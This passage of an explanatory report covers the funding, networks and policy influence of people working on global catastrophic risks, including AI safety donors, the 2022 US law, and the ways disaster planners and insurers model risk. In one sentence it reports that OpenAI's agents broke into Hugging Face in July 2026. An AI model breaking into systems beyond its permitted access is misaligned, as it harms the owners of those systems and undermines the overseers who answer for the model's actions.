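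In the real process, the recommenders also discuss the applicants and revise their curves, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts. SFF adds a simulated recommender whose curves are the average of everyone's, which helps applicants with broad support. It also makes small "speculation grants" so that some groups get money before the round ends.

Twelve recommenders did the judging in the S-Process in 2025: six in the main track, three in a fairness track and three in a freedom track. SFF expected $2 million to $4 million to go through the freedom track, but $14 million did, almost as much as through the main track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, got $1.6 million, only $46,000 of it from the main track. Tallinn's own curves helped to determine these amounts, and he still controls the money.

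About 86 per cent of the total went to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity. Groups working on other global catastrophic risks got about $161,000 between them, or less than half of 1 per cent.

SFF has tried to make the groups it funds less dependent on Tallinn. About $9.7 million of the 2025 total was in matching pledges, which a group can claim only if it raises money elsewhere. For each dollar from another donor, Tallinn might add 50 cents, $1 or $3, up to an agreed limit.

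### What happens when a donor leaves

Groups that depend on a few donors can lose most of their income quickly. The most dramatic case was the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. In February 2022, FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and had committed about $160 million by September, much of it for AI safety, pandemic prevention and effective altruism.

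In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and discovered that the company had used the money to support Bankman-Fried's trading firm. FTX went bankrupt. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some researchers had already hired people or left other jobs because they expected the grants.

Groups that had already received their grants could still lose the money, because bankruptcy lawyers can sometimes recover a company's gifts to repay the people it owes. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed to repay about $27 million. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes a charity director who says effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. AI safety groups have had little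 chance to apply that lesson. In 2025 Coefficient gave them about twelve times as much as SFF did.

A donor can also leave for respectable reasons. The MacArthur Foundation in Chicago was the largest private funder of work on nuclear weapons policy, supplying between a third and a half of the private money by most estimates. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field, after an outside evaluation found that the foundation was unlikely to reach its goals on the uranium and plutonium used in weapons. It made about $30 million in final grants to give groups time to adjust.

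Russia invaded Ukraine a few months later, and governments and journalists had many more questions about nuclear war. The Carnegie Corporation of New York and several other funders stayed in the field. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors interested in the long-term future, started a nuclear programme, but nobody fully replaced MacArthur.

ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, had for years received most of its funding from SFF. At the end of 2024 it learned that it would get far less than it expected because SFF was turning towards AI safety. Denkenberger (2025), one of ALLFED's founders, appealed for $800,000 over the course of the year and warned that without new money ALLFED would have to halve its budget.

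Open Philanthropy discussed the appeal and decided that ALLFED did not fit its programmes. It had never given ALLFED a grant, and Denkenberger says it gave no direct reason. Several readers of the appeal donated amounts from about $100 to about $6,000. Reaching the target would take 134 gifts of $6,000. In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $30,000 for ALLFED, which had already received a speculation grant of $40,000.

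### Is it right to favour AI?

Florian Jehn, who works at ALLFED and led the survey of the literature, thinks the shift to AI has gone too far. When the survey came out in 2025, Jehn wrote that it felt "a bit like a requiem to the field". Jehn had spoken to researchers on other global catastrophic risks over the previous year or so, and all of them were worried about the field's future. Jehn feared that in five years there might have been no AI catastrophe, but most of the groups working on other dangers would have closed.

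Coefficient says it favours AI mainly because of timing. Many experts now expect world-transforming AI sooner than they once did, perhaps within a few years. Coefficient says it is uncertain about this but thinks most of its AI grants would be worthwhile even if progress were slow. It also expects other donors to arrive soon. Organisations need time to hire people and make plans, so a grant today may be worth more than the same amount in two years.

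This is a good argument for spending more on AI, but it doesn't show that AI should get nearly all the money. Denkenberger agrees that AI safety should get more than food resilience. But he argues that because so few people work on how to feed people after a catastrophe, an extra dollar there may do as much good as an extra dollar for AI safety. He adds that ALLFED needs less than 1 per cent of what effective altruists spend on AI safety, and that AI could help to cause the disasters ALLFED prepares for.

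Comparing the two directly involves a lot of guesswork. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance this year of a disaster that blocks the sunlight and would starve a billion people, and that $1 million spent on preparation would prevent one in 10,000 of those deaths. Suppose also that $1 million spent on AI safety would lower the chance of human extinction by one in 100 million:

- **food:** 0.001 × 1 billion × 0.0001 = 100 lives
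- **AI:** 0.00000001 × 8 billion = 80 lives

The two results are close only because of the numbers chosen. Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how much either grant would achieve, and a tenfold change in one guess would be enough to make either cause look far better than the other. Counting future generations as well would add a great deal to the value of preventing extinction, though a famine that destroyed civilisation might affect them too.

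With so much uncertainty, it makes sense to keep a few small groups open in several areas. This would cost the large funders very little. At the rate Coefficient committed money to AI in August 2026, the $800,000 that ALLFED wanted would have taken less than two hours to commit. A group that closes is also hard to restart, because its staff find other jobs and take their knowledge with them.

The shortage does not affect all work on dangers other than AI. Coefficient's biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million for 2026 by the autumn. Research on climate emergencies has its own donors, including the sponsors of the Reykjavík summit, and SFF planned a separate climate round of $2 million to $4 million for 2026. Jehn's warning applies best to nuclear war, food and groups that study several hazards at once.

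Some of these groups have survived so far. In 2026, ALLFED and Penn State published their experiment on crops in a nuclear winter, though much of that work may have begun before the funding fell. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has also kept going, with a smaller team.

### The fortune in AI shares

AI companies may be the next large source of money. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public-benefit fund, which would be worth $75 billion at the same valuation.

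Under an older arrangement, a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI and owns 26 per cent of it, a stake worth about $130 billion according to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. The three amounts total $317 billion. Many employees also plan to donate. Anthropic matches some of its employees' gifts, and for early staff it added three shares for each one they gave.

Charities can spend very little of this money today. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and a fall in the share price would reduce the value of every pledge.

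In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger projected that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole. He was discussing an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff expected about $370 billion in new charitable assets and assumed donors would spend 10 per cent of them each year. Berger called this rate "not a crazy assumption" but said both figures were highly uncertain.

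The political theorist Rob Reich, who debated the estimate with Berger, thought it might be much too high. Wealthy Americans have tended to give away only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year, and private foundations usually have to pay out just 5 per cent. Donors can also put shares into a *donor-advised fund*, an account that gives them a tax deduction at once but sets no deadline for passing the money on to charities. If the assets are worth $400 billion, the annual amount depends heavily on how quickly donors spend them:

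- 10 per cent: $40 billion
- 5 per cent: $20 billion
- 1.5 per cent: $6 billion

But Reich also thought the estimate might be too low, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten or twenty years have less reason to save their money, particularly if they fear a catastrophe on the way.

Most of the money will probably go to other causes. Anthropic has named the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use of its fund, and charities that work on poverty and animal welfare are preparing for large donations. Berger expects the new donors to give well under half of their money on the advice of existing organisations like his. Even so, 1 per cent of $20 billion a year would be $200 million, or 250 times what ALLFED asked for.

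Some organizations need more money, while others have trouble finding staff. Coefficient says it has too few people to investigate grants, and METR has struggled to find enough suitable people to test AI models. ALLFED already had researchers but was preparing to lose some of them. If the new donors copy the existing ones, they may compete for the same AI safety researchers and raise salaries, while smaller groups remain short of money.

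### Can AI wealth pay for independent scrutiny of AI?

AI companies' critics and inspectors increasingly depend on funding from people who became rich from AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked two outside groups to help analyse the break-in. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit that had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Coefficient's staff have since recommended giving it more than $70 million over two years.

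Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this makes funding for independent scrutiny depend on the value of the companies being scrutinized. If AI shares fell sharply, groups like Redwood could lose funding just when companies were under pressure to spend less on safety. Donors who still held shares would also lose money if an investigation they had funded damaged the company.

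The couple behind Coefficient were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told *The New York Times* that they moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the charitable money may still rise or fall with Anthropic's share price. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

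A funder with ties to one company can also benefit from harsh criticism of another. Redwood was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. There is no sign that such an interest affected Redwood's work, but OpenAI's supporters could use the connection to dismiss a finding they dislike.

Tallinn is in a similar position. He led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and SFF's 2025 round recommended $311,000 for SaferAI, a group that rates how well AI companies manage risk. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes Tallinn as SaferAI's main funder and adds that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI has lowered its ratings three times, which suggests it isn't simply being friendly. But the article argues that SaferAI should publish a policy on conflicts of interest, as medical researchers would have to.

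Disclosure rules would help readers judge a report, but they would not make its authors more independent. Donors could increase that independence by selling their AI shares early, promising money for many years in advance, and giving up any say in what an investigator publishes. Governments could also pay for more of the testing, but a government that wants to win an AI race may not welcome bad news about its leading companies.

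Reich also objects to large donors more broadly. He regards philanthropy on this scale as an exercise of power, which a democracy should examine even when the cause is good. Berger replies that donors can help people whom voters and markets neglect, such as children in poor countries who need a malaria vaccine. Work on global catastrophes fits his argument quite well, because most of the people it might save live in other countries or have not been born. But those people have no more say over what a donor does than over what a foreign government does.

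Some critics think the donors are paying for alarm rather than scrutiny. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and the media, has spent years tracing money from effective altruists to groups that warn about AI. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier tally of more than $1 billion from a small group of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI.

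In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a map of this funding with a total of $2.9 billion. The total combines money donors have already given with money she projects they will give, so it is neither an annual budget nor a record of spending. Projected money may never arrive, as happened to the Future Fund's grantees in 2022. A large figure is still plausible, since Coefficient's AI commitments for 2024 to 2026 alone should exceed $1.5 billion. But much of that pays for technical research and training rather than campaigns, and the size of the grants can't show why the public distrusts AI.

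## What links the groups, and have they changed what governments do?

The groups meet at a few conferences, read some of the same websites and sometimes write papers together, but no organisation directs them. Several governments have adopted their vocabulary and commissioned reports on global catastrophic risk, but few, if any, seem to have changed their emergency plans as a result.

### Conferences and roundtables

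The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) hosts the best-known meeting that covers many hazards. The programme for its *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2024* (2024) begins with a talk by Mami Mizutori, who had recently led the UN's office for disaster risk reduction. One of her two respondents came from the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which advises diplomats in Geneva.

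The 2026 conference took place at Magdalene College on 17 and 18 September. According to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2026), it was for "the existential and catastrophic risk community" and had sessions on climate breakdown, AI and health security. The announced themes did not include nuclear war, eruptions or asteroids. A ticket cost £120, or £60 for students, so for many people travel would have been a bigger obstacle than the fee. A volcanologist who doesn't see herself as part of this community also has little reason to attend.

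American meetings tend to be about technology. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (2026) held a one-day symposium on emerging technologies in April, with experts from around the San Francisco Bay Area. The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute spent 18 months running roundtables on how AI affects nuclear weapons, biosecurity, cyberattacks and military decisions. These brought together arms control and AI experts but did not cover natural hazards. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) describes the gala that followed at the International Spy Museum in Washington, where more than 200 people watched a Republican and a Democratic senator receive awards.

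None of these general meetings seems to have produced anything as definite as the agreement on mirror life, perhaps because the scientists who reached that agreement were all discussing the same organism.

Effective altruists have a separate network, which is probably better than the academic one at moving people and money between work on different hazards. Their EA Global conferences consist largely of one-to-one meetings, so a student interested in pandemics can talk to a funder, an AI researcher and a possible employer in one afternoon. The organisers choose who attends. Anyone can write on the movement's online forum, where researchers post summaries of their papers, such as *No place to hide*, and appeal for money. But an arms controller in Geneva or an epidemiologist in Lagos may not know that people on the forum are debating their subject.

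### Shared lists of papers and threats

Researchers have also tried to keep track of one another's work. The bibliography by Shackelford and colleagues uses software, trained on articles that researchers have tagged by hand, to look for relevant new ones. This saves a lot of reading. However, most of the taggers are generalists, so the software may overlook a specialist's paper written in different terms.

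A *horizon scan* is a search for dangers that few people have studied. Participants usually propose possible threats, score them privately, discuss the results and then score them again. Jehn and colleagues mention a 2024 scan led by Dal Prá that looked for neglected catastrophic risks. A scan can reveal only what its participants can imagine, so the results depend heavily on who takes part.

*What could go wrong?* compares several lists of dangers made by other organisations, including the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report*. The Forum asks experts about the next two and ten years, so a giant volcanic eruption, which is unlikely in any one decade, can easily rank below inflation.

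### Sorting catastrophes by how they happen

A list of hazards doesn't show what they have in common. Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a framework that divides every catastrophe into three parts:

- **The critical system that fails.** This is any system whose disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. There are seven groups, from physical and chemical cycles through cells, organs and whole bodies to ecosystems and human systems such as food and healthcare.
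- **The way the harm spreads.** Wind and ocean currents can carry it, and so can human networks such as air travel and the internet. Some threats, such as viruses and computer worms, also copy themselves.
- **The failure to prevent or limit it.** Individuals, small groups, institutions and the international system can all fail.

Suppose a dangerous virus escapes from a laboratory. Avin and colleagues outline this case, and the details are easy to fill in:

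1. The virus damages people's lungs. Hospitals fill up, and so many workers are ill or afraid to leave home that food deliveries begin to fail too.
2. The virus multiplies in each person it infects. It travels through the air within a room and by plane between continents.
3. A technician made a mistake or underestimated the danger. The laboratory had too few staff and rewarded quick results. No outside inspector had the power to make it improve.

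If the same virus had come from farm animals, the first two steps would be the same, but the third would differ because the main failure might be that the government employed too few vets to spot the disease. Vaccines and cleaner indoor air would therefore help in both cases, but laboratory inspections would help only if the virus came from a laboratory.

The framework can also connect hazards that look unrelated. Asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear war can all block sunlight, so resilient foods would be useful after any of them. Someone who studies only one of these hazards might undervalue such foods.

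But a measure that helps against several dangers may not be the best use of money, because, as Avin and colleagues point out, that also depends on how likely the dangers are, how well the measure works and what it costs. Their framework has no figures for any of these. It also becomes unwieldy, since seven groups of systems, three kinds of spread and four levels of failure make 84 combinations, and a real disaster would involve several at once. They completed a table of systems and kinds of spread but found levels of failure too difficult to include.

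A framework this broad also depends on knowledge from many other disciplines, and that knowledge can go out of date. Avin and colleagues cite Easter Island as a society that collapsed after its people cut down too many palms. A 2024 study of ancient DNA from the island found no sign that the population had collapsed in this way.

### Should one body be in charge?

Avin and colleagues suggested a central repository to deal with this problem. Experts on each system and each kind of failure would write short summaries of the evidence, and editors from several disciplines would keep them consistent and up to date. A government facing an unfamiliar threat could also use the repository to find the right specialists quickly. The arrangement would not give anyone authority over researchers.

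Other proposals go further. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study these risks in New Zealand, want a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, who could examine risks across all government departments. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that campaigns on many hazards, wants stronger international law and institutions. Its *Conclusion* describes its work with the UN, the G20 and other groups of countries. The foundation expects some institutions to reform and new networks to grow beside them, and doesn't rely on creating a single new authority.

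Specialists write much of the Global Challenges Foundation's material. Its *Global Catastrophic Risk Report 2026* has a section by Johan Rockström, who co-wrote *Climate Endgame*. ASRA's *Facing Global Risks* (2024) similarly urges governments to study how risks affect one another. These groups mostly try to persuade officials, so Seth Baum's complaint that experts have left ordinary citizens out could apply to them.

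Putting one body in charge of all catastrophic risks would have drawbacks. The asteroid network works well partly because it has a narrow job and clear measures of success. It would be harder to check whether an office for all catastrophes was doing well. If the office belonged to the UN and needed every country's consent, it could stall, as the Biological Weapons Convention has. A single body might also commit the whole field to one ranking of the dangers, and a mistake in that ranking would affect everyone's work. Several independent groups waste some effort, but they can criticise one another, and the rest can carry on if one closes.

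These objections are much weaker against a small office that shares results and looks for gaps. Its main difficulty would be funding, since most funders would rather pay for new research than for maintaining a database.

### The American law of 2022

The United States has gone further than most countries in putting the generalists' ideas into law. In June 2022 Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). An article in Breaking Defense supported the bill, arguing that different agencies dealt with pandemics, nuclear weapons and new technologies, each with its own priorities and budget, and that nobody had ever assessed the dangers together.

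The original bill would have set up a committee from across the government. In the final version, Congress gave the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), who had to consult officials from more than a dozen other departments and agencies. The measure passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. This was a practical way to get it through, but the vote is therefore little evidence of how many members of Congress cared about catastrophic risks such as supervolcanoes.

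The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, sets four tasks:

1. Assess global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. The first report was due within a year, and another is due every ten years.
2. Add an annex to each of the main federal emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe.
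3. Test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding the annex.
4. Report to Congress within a year of the exercise.

The annex must cover an extreme case in which power, transport, communications and other essential systems have failed, state and local governments can barely function, and the armed forces are too busy to help much.

However, Congress set no deadline for the annex. The deadlines for the exercise and the second report depend on it, so if nobody writes the annex, neither ever becomes due. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary gains no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports, and the law provides no money for them.

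### From the RAND assessment to FEMA

FEMA and the science branch of the Department of Homeland Security gave the first task, the assessment, to a research centre run by RAND, an American think tank, as Pielke records. RAND published a substantial report in 2024, after the legal deadline of December 2023.

The RAND report *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examined AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. The expected increase comes from dangers that people create or make worse, not from asteroids or supervolcanoes. The report also identified uncoordinated governance as a problem across several of the risks.

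The six hazards closely follow the examples Congress gave, except that Congress referred to emerging technologies in general rather than AI specifically. Solar storms are not among the six. The next assessment, including any update on AI, isn't due until December 2033.

There is little public evidence that the government has completed the other tasks. FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan*, the kind of plan that Congress wanted to extend, has annexes on practical matters such as communications and public information. FEMA has not publicised an annex or exercise of the kind the law describes.

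FEMA's priorities have also changed. The Trump administration wants states and communities to do more for themselves after disasters. In May 2026 a council appointed to review FEMA recommended better regional coordination, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly* says could support a response led by local people and survivors. That might work well after a flood, but it is close to the opposite of what Congress wanted in 2022, when it told planners to assume that local governments would be unable to function. Udvardy (2026) accuses the administration of "destructive attacks on FEMA" in *FEMA Review Council Report, Like President Trump, Is Out of Touch*. Udvardy works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes much of the administration's policy. Whether or not the accusation is fair, FEMA is unlikely to make preparing for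 a supervolcanic eruption its first priority during such a dispute.

The law is also losing its Senate sponsors. Portman retired eleven days after it came into force, and Peters will leave in January 2027.

The 2022 Act changed what the government studied, but there is much less evidence that it changed what the government would do in a catastrophe. It is also unclear how much credit generalists deserve for the Act. Congress used their terms, which suggests that someone involved had read their work, but the bill followed two years of Covid-19, which gave politicians an obvious reason to worry about disasters.

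### The Pact for the Future

World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future at the United Nations in September 2024. Near the start of the text, they warn of "rising catastrophic and existential risks", a phrase few diplomats would have used twenty years earlier.

The generalists had a clear route to the UN. In 2023 its disaster office published a study of existential risk and new technology, led by Maxime Stauffer, a co-founder of the Simon Institute. But governments were more willing to accept the generalists' language than to give up power. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted the authority to convene governments, companies and other organisations as soon as a major global shock occurred. In the Pact, governments asked him only to consider ways to improve the UN's response within his existing authority.

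Governments agreed to more on AI. In an agreement attached to the Pact, they promised an international scientific panel on it, and the General Assembly created one with 40 members in August 2025. The Pact isn't legally binding, and it didn't set up a similar panel for global catastrophes in general.

### New Zealand and the search for a refuge

New Zealand ought to be a promising place for this kind of campaign. It is remote and grows far more food than it needs, so researchers often name it as a country that might survive a nuclear winter. But it imports most of its fuel and medicine, and could be cut off from both.

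Boyd founded Adapt Research, a small consultancy that has pressed the government to plan for this. In August 2025 officials published a draft briefing on the country's resilience to hazards. Boyd and Wilson complained that it focused on familiar local dangers and left out nuclear war, huge volcanic eruptions abroad and engineered pandemics.

They have had more success locally. In September 2025 the regional council in Canterbury invited them to speak as it worked on a food resilience strategy. Adapt Research also published a survey that found New Zealanders want their government to take catastrophic threats seriously. The result is encouraging for the campaign, but people asked about a frightening danger will usually agree that someone should prepare for it, and Boyd and Wilson co-wrote the survey. In June 2026 Adapt Research (2026) was still arguing that risk experts give too little weight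 to unlikely disasters that cross borders.

Boyd and seven colleagues reviewed 152 papers to find out what a government should do to prepare. The team included volcanologists, a food researcher and an expert on cyberattacks, so the work is a good example of cooperation between people who study different hazards. A database search for *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) found 3,200 documents, but only 75 proved relevant on close reading. Experts on the team added 77 that the search had missed, many of which were not explicitly about global catastrophic risk.

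The review covers disasters that block the sun, destroy infrastructure or spread disease. No country does well against all three. Australia comes up most often as resilient, but it too depends on trade, and its alliance with the United States could make it a target in a nuclear war. Many strengths are also weaknesses in a different disaster:

| Feature | When it helps | When it harms |
|---|---|---|
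| Remoteness | A country can close its borders in a pandemic | Help is far away if the power grid fails |
| Large industrial base | Factories can switch to making resilient foods | It relies on digital systems and long supply chains |
| Small farms that use little fertiliser | Harvests hold up if industry stops | There is less food to begin with |
| Wind and solar power | It lowers emissions in normal times | Output falls when smoke or ash blocks the sun |

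Good government, low inequality and public trust appear to help in every kind of disaster. A country can improve these, but it can't change whether it is in the southern hemisphere. Much of the evidence comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people and other places about 194. But Covid-19 killed far less than 1 per cent of humanity, and a disease that killed a tenth might break down trust even in well-run countries.

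The evidence is thin on resilience to giant eruptions, large cyberattacks and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. Researchers have studied resilience to nuclear war and pandemics much more. The reviewers also counted a feature as helpful even if only one paper linked it to resilience. A small group of researchers wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand, so the two countries may do well in the review partly because people have studied them.

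After Jehn published an online summary of *No place to hide* (2026), one reader asked how much anyone could trust such assessments when most of the disasters have not happened in modern times. The reader recalled that some countries expected to cope well with Covid-19 had not. The review is therefore a better guide to what governments should investigate than to where people should live. According to *No place to hide*, most governments currently spend little or nothing on preparing for global catastrophes.

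### What Cambridge claims

The University of Cambridge, which CSER is part of, gives a much more positive account of the field's influence. It credits the centre with making governments and AI companies around the world pay more attention to existential risk. For example, it says CSER created a group of members of Parliament interested in future generations, inspired a campaign for a law to protect those generations, and changed international norms about how to assess risks and publish AI research.

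The parliamentary group was one of hundreds in the British Parliament, and such groups have no power to make policy. The bill that the campaign supported did not become law.

The claim about AI research is harder to check. In 2018 researchers from CSER and elsewhere published a report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI, and suggested that scientists should sometimes hold back dangerous results. A year later OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 for this reason. But OpenAI staff had helped write the report, so it is unclear whether they learned from the Cambridge researchers or already held these views.

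Universities write accounts like this to show that their research is useful, so they have no reason to include cases where ministers ignored it. Even an accurate list of successes can't show what would have happened without the centre. More convincing evidence would be officials naming a decision they had changed and the evidence that changed it, or a comparison of the centre's successes with everything it had tried to achieve.

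### Money in the 2026 elections

Some people worried about AI now fund political candidates instead of relying on advice. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports an analysis which found that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates in the US elections by mid-October 2026. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, as well as Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community. Eliosoff gave to both parties because he feared that money from the AI industry would frighten politicians into silence.

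The main industry group was Leading the Future, which received money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one set of national rules instead of different laws in each state. Curi reports that Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt by OpenAI's staff. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the industry's groups changed tactics after a backlash from both parties.

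After the vote, Gage counted $44.4 million of spending by political groups that wanted tighter rules and $27.9 million by groups on the industry's side (*The AI Factions*, 2026). Fear of catastrophe was not the only motive behind the $44.4 million. Guardrails Alliance, for example, has support from teachers' unions as well as AI workers, and Gage puts it among those who worry more about who controls AI than about the technology. Some of the money was also tied to the industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit whose allied groups backed candidates in favour of regulation.

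The general election went well for the supporters of regulation, though the swing to the Democrats may partly explain why. Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered, and all ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance or a similar group opposed also lost. Most of those ten were Republicans, and the Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives.

Public First's network provides a fairer test because it supported candidates from both parties. The Democrats it supported won and most of the Republicans lost, which suggests that party mattered more than the money. Many voters were also angry about local data centres, an issue that has little to do with human extinction. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so the spending has not yet led to a law.

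## How does the community compare with others that reduce risk?

Four older groups also try to reduce large risks: disaster planners, insurers, the climate scientists of the IPCC, and nuclear arms controllers. They differ from the community in who gives them a mandate, what evidence they use, who pays them, who answers for mistakes and what counts as success. The contrast is sharpest with the generalists, who mostly choose their own subjects, rely on private donations and have no official duty to anyone. It is weaker with hazard specialists, many of whom already work inside official systems, as NASA's asteroid hunters do.

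### Disaster planners and the Sendai Framework

Disaster planners try to stop earthquakes, floods, storms and similar events from killing people and destroying property. They include engineers, civil protection officers and aid workers, and governments pay for most of their work. Their main international agreement is the Sendai Framework, which UN members adopted in Sendai, Japan, in March 2015. It sets seven voluntary global targets for 2030.

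The framework's stated scope includes nearly everything that worries catastrophe researchers. PreventionWeb's *Sendai Framework at a Glance*, a page from the UN disaster office's website, gives that scope as large and small disasters, "frequent and infrequent", from natural or man-made hazards, including biological and technological ones. A giant eruption or an engineered pandemic would therefore count. The biggest gap is war, including nuclear war, because the definition of a hazard that governments later agreed on for the framework excludes armed conflict.

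Disaster planners often say that there is no such thing as a natural disaster, because although an earthquake is natural, the number of deaths depends on where people live and how they build. In January 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 killed at least 100,000 people in Haiti. The following month an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 killed about 500 in Chile, though it released roughly 500 times as much energy. Chile enforced strict building rules and Haiti had hardly any. Vulnerability explains only part of the difference, because Haiti's earthquake struck next to the crowded capital, while Chile's began off the coast, with far fewer people close to it.

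Catastrophe researchers borrowed their four-part division of risk from this field, and some have adopted the slogan too. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Seth Baum challenged the idea of a "natural" global catastrophe. Humanity's long record of surviving eruptions and asteroids is weak evidence of how modern civilisation would cope, because our ancestors did not depend on power grids or imported fertiliser. This matters more for global catastrophes than for extinction, since eight billion people are harder to wipe out than a few thousand hunter-gatherers but have a food supply that is easier to disrupt.

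Other parts of the planners' approach are poorly suited to global catastrophes. Nobody can stop an earthquake, so planners concentrate on reducing the harm. People cause nuclear wars, engineered diseases and dangerous AI systems, and could choose not to, so researchers on these hazards put most of their effort into prevention. Some also doubt that reducing vulnerability would help in the very worst cases. Stored grain, for example, would be little use against an AI system that was able and willing to kill everyone.

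Disaster planners can usually assume that help will come from outside the affected area. After a flood, neighbouring regions send food, engineers and money. One of the Sendai Framework's best-known aims is to "build back better", which is possible only if other places can still produce building materials such as cement. After a nuclear winter, there might be no unaffected region to send help.

The planners' way of measuring success is also hard to copy. One Sendai target is a lower average death rate from disasters in 2020–2030 than in 2005–2015. UN figures that leave out Covid-19 show the rate roughly halving. But a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year has only about a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given decade. In the other 99 per cent of decades, the death rate would be the same whether governments had prepared for it well or not at all.

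Some of the other targets measure preparation instead of deaths, for example by counting the countries that have a national disaster strategy or a working early warning system. Catastrophe researchers could easily adopt similar targets, such as the number of countries with a written plan for feeding their people after a worldwide harvest failure.

Disaster experts are sometimes held personally responsible for their mistakes. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over reassuring statements made before an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila. An appeal court cleared the scientists two years later, and many seismologists thought the original verdict outrageous. No researcher has faced anything similar over an estimate of extinction risk. Jonathan Wiener, an American legal scholar whom Jehn and colleagues cite, has pointed out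 that the law would be a weak deterrent anyway, because nobody could prosecute those responsible for a catastrophe that had destroyed the courts.

### How insurers draw a loss curve

Insurers have a strong reason to estimate rare disasters well, because they pay for their mistakes. Until the 1990s many of them set prices for hurricane cover largely from past claims. In August 1992 Hurricane Andrew hit Florida. Karen Clark, whose company had built one of the first computer models of hurricane losses, estimated within hours that insurers might have to pay more than $13 billion. Many people in the industry thought this far too high. The bill came to about $15.5 billion and bankrupted eleven insurers. Most of the survivors began to use *catastrophe models* like Clark's, which work in four steps:

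1. **Events.** The modellers simulate perhaps 10,000 years of hurricanes, with realistic paths and wind speeds. Many of these storms are worse than any on record.
2. **Property.** The insurer supplies the location, value and construction of every building it covers.
3. **Damage.** For each storm, the program works out the wind at each building and the likely damage. The same gust might cost a brick house 5 per cent of its value and a mobile home half.
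4. **Payment.** The program applies the terms of each policy, such as the part of a loss that the customer has to bear.

The first three steps correspond closely to hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The result is the insurer's total losses for each of the 10,000 simulated years, which the insurer ranks from most to least costly. The fiftieth most costly year gives the 1-in-200 loss, because 50 out of 10,000 is 1 in 200. Losses should reach or exceed this amount about once every 200 years. Repeating this for every rank produces a *loss curve*, which shows how likely the insurer is to lose at least any given sum in a year. The average loss across all 10,000 years is the average annual loss, an important part of the price of a policy.

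### The 1-in-200 rule

European Union rules in force since 2016 require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 years. Britain has a similar rule. American regulators use a different system, in which the usual test for hurricanes and earthquakes is a 1-in-100-year loss.

To see what such a rule leaves out, imagine that all the world's insurers were one company and that it faced only two possible disasters:

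- a 1-in-50 loss of $200 billion: $200 billion ÷ 50 = $4 billion a year on average
- a 1-in-1,000 loss of $50 trillion: $50,000 billion ÷ 1,000 = $50 billion a year on average

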